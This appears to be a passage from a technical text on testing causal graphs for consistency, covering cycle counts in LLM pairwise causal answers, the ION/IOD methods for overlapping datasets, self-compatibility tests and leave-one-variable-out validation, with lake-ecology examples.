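A common way to get a causal graph from a language model is to ask about two variables at a time. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, show that this would produce the wrong graph even if every answer were right. Suppose smoking causes respiratory disease only by damaging the lungs. Someone asked only about smoking and respiratory disease should say that smoking causes the disease, but drawing an arrow for that answer adds a direct effect that doesn't exist.

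But the extra arrow still points from an earlier variable to a later one. If the true graph is acyclic, correct pairwise answers therefore never form a cycle, so a cycle shows that at least one answer is wrong.

Vashishtha and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about the variables in graphs that human experts had drawn, and counted the cycles:

| Graph | Variables | Cycles, GPT-3.5 | Cycles, GPT-4 |
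|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Asia | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Covid-19 | 11 | over 1,000 | 15 |
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 684 | 1 |
| Child | 20 | over 3,000 | over 10,000 |
| Neuropathic | 22 | over 5,000 | over 10,000 |

These counts exaggerate the number of mistakes. Suppose 20 variables have a fixed order and each has an arrow to every later one. Reversing the arrow from the first variable to the last creates 262,143 cycles, because a path from the first to the last can pass through any non-empty selection of the 18 in between. That one mistake creates 987 cycles even if we count only those with up to five variables.

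To reduce the cycles, Vashishtha and colleagues asked the model about three variables at once and told it to avoid a cycle among them. Each pair appears in many triplets, and a majority vote decides its direction. The merged graphs with up to eight variables had no cycles. But GPT-3.5's merged answers still contained 391 cycles for Child and 772 for Neuropathic, because majority votes can create cycles, as they did with the famine experts.

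A final step removed the arrows with the most divided votes. The resulting variable order contradicted only one arrow in the true Child graph and three in the true Neuropathic graph. However, 10 of the 20 variables in Child and 13 of the 22 in Neuropathic had no arrows left, so making fewer claims accounted for much of the consistency.

People also give pairwise answers that form cycles. Fifteen annotators with some training in science or engineering, but none in causality, answered questions about four small graphs. Their pairwise answers produced an average of three cycles on a seven-variable graph and 0.67 on a six-variable one, while their answers about triplets produced none. But the comparison favours triplets, because someone with access to the true graph settled any tied votes.

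GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their counts are a poor guide to current models, but the check works for any model. As with probabilities, a cycle may result from how the questions were asked.

### Graphs learned from overlapping datasets

Causal discovery methods infer a graph from data, often without any experiments. Many start by testing which variables are independent. Suppose that in one dataset, sunlight and phosphate are independent, but each is related to algae. If algae affected phosphate, sunlight would be related to phosphate too, so the method infers a graph in which sunlight and phosphate both affect algae.

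A second dataset covers rainfall, phosphate and algae. Rainfall and algae are independent, but each is related to phosphate. By the same reasoning, algae affect phosphate. The two graphs have opposite arrows between phosphate and algae, so no acyclic graph contains both. Yet the two datasets can have the same distribution over phosphate and algae, in which case some joint distribution over all the variables matches both datasets.

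*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) gives an abstract example of this conflict in which the faulty assumption is *faithfulness*. This is the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, and not because effects happen to cancel.

Suppose rainfall at the lake really affects phosphate, and phosphate affects algae. Algae bloom in 20%, 50% and 80% of weeks with low, medium and high phosphate. In dry weeks, phosphate is always medium. In wet weeks, rain dilutes it to low half the time and washes in enough fertiliser to make it high the other half. These two effects cancel, so algae bloom in 50% of weeks whether it rains or not, and the method reverses an arrow.

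Sampling error can have the same result without exact cancellation. Suppose the effects are linear, rainfall and phosphate have a correlation of 0.3, and so do phosphate and algae. Rainfall and algae then have a correlation of only 0.09. A standard test at the 5% level would miss it about 85% of the time with 100 weeks of data, and about 19% of the time with 1,000. More data would therefore remove most conflicts of this kind, but not conflicts that come from a false assumption.

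The method in the example also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Without that assumption, the first dataset shows only that algae don't affect phosphate, and the second only that phosphate doesn't affect algae. A hidden variable that affects both algae and phosphate would make the two results consistent. That explanation would be wrong here, so a method that allows hidden common causes can miss an error.

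### Listing every joint graph

*Integrating Locally Learned Causal Structures with Overlapping Variables* (Danks, Glymour and Tillman, 2008) introduced ION, an algorithm that combines such graphs and allows hidden variables. It takes the graph learned from each dataset and lists the joint graphs that imply the same independences among that dataset's variables, for every dataset. Given enough data, the list contains everything we can learn about the joint graph from those independences. If an arrow appears in every graph on the list, we can accept it even if no dataset contains both of its variables.

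An empty list means that no acyclic graph fits all the inputs. The cause may be an error in one of the learned graphs, datasets that describe different systems, or feedback in the system, and an empty list isn't enough to tell which.

In 2011, Tillman and Spirtes published IOD, a successor to ION. When several datasets can test the same independence, IOD pools their results, so a chance difference between two samples is less likely to produce contradictory graphs. Some later methods allow for a few wrong test results and look for the graph that contradicts the least evidence. These methods always return a graph, so a conflict no longer shows up as an empty list. *ION-C* (Nair, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) restates ION's task as logical rules and uses a general-purpose solver to list the graphs.

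Knowing the order of events shortens the list of possible graphs. If people always measure phosphate the week before algae, we can rule out every graph in which algae affect phosphate. The rainfall dataset alone then conflicts with the known order, unless there is a hidden common cause. A mistaken belief about the order would empty the list just as easily, so the assumed order needs as much scrutiny as the data.

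Experiments on separate causes provide another check. Suppose neither aerators nor phosphate affects the other, and no hidden variable affects both algae and one of these causes. The unknowns are four bloom rates, one for each combination of the two causes. Garrido Mejia and colleagues count four equations for these rates and conclude that experiments on one cause at a time determine them.

But one of the equations follows from the other three. If each cause is present half the time, independently of the other, blooms that occur when, and only when, exactly one cause is present give the same results as blooms that occur at random. The experiments therefore leave one number free.

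The spare equation can still reveal a conflict. The average bloom rate from the aerator experiment, weighted by how often the aerators usually run, must equal the average from the phosphate experiment, weighted by how often phosphate is usually present. Suppose the aerators run half the time, and the bloom rate is 0.6 when they are on and 0.4 when they are off. The average is 0.50. If phosphate is present 60% of the time, and the rate is 0.9 with it and 0.1 without it, the average is 0.58. The averages differ, so no joint causal model that meets the assumptions can reproduce both experiments.

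### Predicting combinations nobody has observed

Causal claims can conflict with each other, and a joint causal model can also conflict with data that nobody has collected yet. Janzing (2018) argues in *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension* that such models predict how variables relate even if no dataset contains them together, and that we can therefore refute a causal model without intervening.

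In the simplest case, X affects Y, Y affects Z, and neither pair has a common cause. The only acyclic graph that fits is the chain X → Y → Z, so X and Z must be independent given Y. Exactly one joint distribution is then consistent with both the causal claims and the tables for (X, Y) and (Y, Z). It is the same maximum-entropy joint that served as a default when two models shared only their sensor readings, but here it is a prediction that measuring X and Z together could refute.

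Janzing also retells an example with four variables, which can be adapted to a lake. One dataset covers phosphate, algae and fish deaths, and another covers phosphate, lack of oxygen and fish deaths. Phosphate and fish deaths are related, but become independent once we know either the algae or the oxygen level alone. Every route from phosphate to fish deaths must then pass through both algae and oxygen, so algae and oxygen must be related, although neither dataset contains both.

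If the effects are linear, we can also predict how strongly algae and lack of oxygen are correlated. Suppose phosphate has a correlation of 0.5 with algae, 0.25 with lack of oxygen and 0.125 with fish deaths, and fish deaths have a correlation of 0.25 with algae and 0.5 with lack of oxygen. These correlations alone would allow any value from −0.5 to about 0.93. If the system is also acyclic and faithful, the correlation must be 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

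Janzing uses learning theory to explain why a graph that succeeds on observed combinations of variables might also succeed on others. Each set of variables measured together is a training example, and each unmeasured set is a test case. A graph on ten variables implies answers to 11,520 questions about whether two variables are independent given some of the others. There are 2¹¹⁵²⁰ possible lists of answers, but only about 2⁶² acyclic graphs. A graph that is right on many of these questions is therefore unlikely to be right by luck, and will probably be right on most of the rest too.

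The guarantee requires the unmeasured sets of variables to resemble the measured ones, as if both were drawn at random. This is a serious limitation for a human and an AI, because we can measure many sets within each model, but the unmeasured sets all combine the human's variables with the AI's.

A model that passes may still have its arrows the wrong way round. The chains X → Y → Z and Z → Y → X imply the same independence, so independence tests on passive observations of these three variables can't tell them apart. Budroni and colleagues work out which graphs can't be refuted by any tables with a given overlap pattern. For example, tables that cover only the pairs (X, Y) and (Y, Z) can never rule out the chain X → Y → Z, because joining them at Y gives a joint distribution that fits it.

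### The self-compatibility test

Faller and colleagues use compatibility to test discovery methods when nobody knows the true graph. They run the same method on all the variables and then on smaller subsets, and check whether the results could come from one causal model. The test has two versions:

- *Graphical compatibility*: some joint graph gives every learned graph when we drop the missing variables. Dropping a variable leaves an arrow between its cause and its effect, and marks a hidden common cause between two of its effects.
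- *Interventional compatibility*: some joint model agrees with every effect that the learned graphs imply.

The learned graphs will be compatible if all the data come from one acyclic causal model, the method's assumptions hold for every subset of the variables, and the sample is large enough. A conflict therefore means that an assumption is false or that sampling error changed a graph. It shows that the method is unreliable on these data, but it doesn't show that any particular graph is wrong, since even the graph for all the variables could still be right by luck.

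The main experiment used 100 simulated datasets, each with ten observed variables, up to three hidden ones and 1,000 samples. Faller and colleagues ran RCD, a method that assumes linear effects but allows hidden common causes, on the full data and on 40 random five-variable subsets. They measured how often the learned graphs conflicted about the effect of one variable on another, counting only pairs for which at least one graph gave a definite result.

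Many graphs were incompatible even though the data met RCD's assumptions, which shows how easily learning errors can look like a real conflict. The score still correlated with the number of mistakes in the learned graph, at 0.52 after adjusting for how many connections the true graph had. When Faller and colleagues used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, they picked the more accurate one in 68% of cases and the less accurate one in 28%.

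The interventional score did not correlate positively with the mistakes of PC and GES, two methods that assume no hidden common causes. Choosing between the two methods by this score gave the worse graph in 40% of cases and the better one in 28%. This is probably because leaving out a common cause makes it hidden, so the test violates the methods' assumption. Choosing by the graphical score worked better, giving the better graph in 43% of cases and the worse one in 25%.

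A method can also pass because its graphs imply very little. Faller and colleagues describe one that ranks variables by entropy, draws an arrow from each variable to every later one, and adds a hidden common cause to every pair. Its graphs are always compatible because the size of their effects can never be determined from observational data.

The results were similar on real measurements of proteins in cells. RCD got a mediocre graphical score but a perfect interventional one, probably because its graph implied no definite effects. Another method, FCI, got a perfect graphical score when it used a test that doesn't assume linear relationships. But even the most accurate graph from any method differed from the accepted one in 20 places, so compatibility, though necessary for a good set of graphs, is far from sufficient.

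Other tests look for different signs of error. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026), for example, uses unusual events to refute a graph.

### Leaving one variable out

Self-compatibility has no natural threshold for how much disagreement is acceptable. *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (Schkoda, Faller and colleagues, 2024) supplies one through a test based on numerical prediction. The test takes a full dataset and treats X and Y as if they had never been observed together. It runs the discovery method once without Y and once without X, uses the two resulting graphs to predict the correlation between X and Y, and compares the prediction with the real correlation.

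Like the two models that shared only their sensor readings, the two reduced datasets usually leave a range of possible joint distributions, which the graphs have to narrow. If they show that X and Y have no direct link, and that no hidden common cause connects either variable to its direct causes, the prediction is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | z) · P(z | x), summed over all z,

where z lists the values of the direct causes of X and Y.

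The prediction has to beat a baseline that uses no causal knowledge. The basic version is the maximum-entropy joint, which puts all the other variables into z. Suppose sunlight and phosphate each have a correlation of 0.6 with algae, the only other variable, and the effects are linear. The baseline then predicts a correlation of 0.36 between sunlight and phosphate, while a graph in which both affect algae and are otherwise unconnected predicts 0. For a fairer comparison, Schkoda and colleagues usually give the baseline as many randomly chosen variables as there are direct causes.

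In simulations with the correct graphs, the causal predictions beat the baseline. With learned graphs, the error grew with the number of mistakes in the graphs. The test can't always give an answer, because the two graphs may not show whether X and Y are linked. With the larger samples, it gave no answer in 23% of runs for DirectLiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes, and in 3% for RCD. With 100 samples, it gave no answer in about 52% of runs for RCD, because RCD found hidden common causes almost everywhere and rarely assigned a direction.

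Schkoda and colleagues also tried two real datasets, the protein measurements and a study of 1,126 plots of grassland. The errors were:

| Dataset | Graph | Causal prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Learned by DirectLiNGAM | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| Proteins | Accepted graph | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Grassland | Learned by DirectLiNGAM | 0.403 | 0.376 |
| Grassland | Published graph | 0.354 | 0.436 |

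DirectLiNGAM did slightly worse than the baseline on both datasets, so there is little reason to trust its graphs here. Only the published grassland graph did better than the baseline. The accepted protein graph did no better, and other researchers have questioned it too. RCD connected almost every pair of variables in both datasets, so the test could not evaluate it.

A human and an AI could use the same idea before they fill in a translation table. In the earlier example with a single sensor, the two models allow a healthy lake and A1 = 1 to occur together on 20% to 40% of days. If the AI computes A1 from the sensor reading alone, the causal chain runs from the lake's health to the reading to A1, and the figure must be 26%. If A1 tracks something that affects the reading but is unrelated to the lake's health, the figure must be 20%.

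Labelling both variables on 400 days would give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, small enough to tell these two explanations apart fairly well. A result of 35% would refute both. The human and the AI would then have to look for a causal connection that neither explanation includes, or check whether they mean the same thing by "normal reading".
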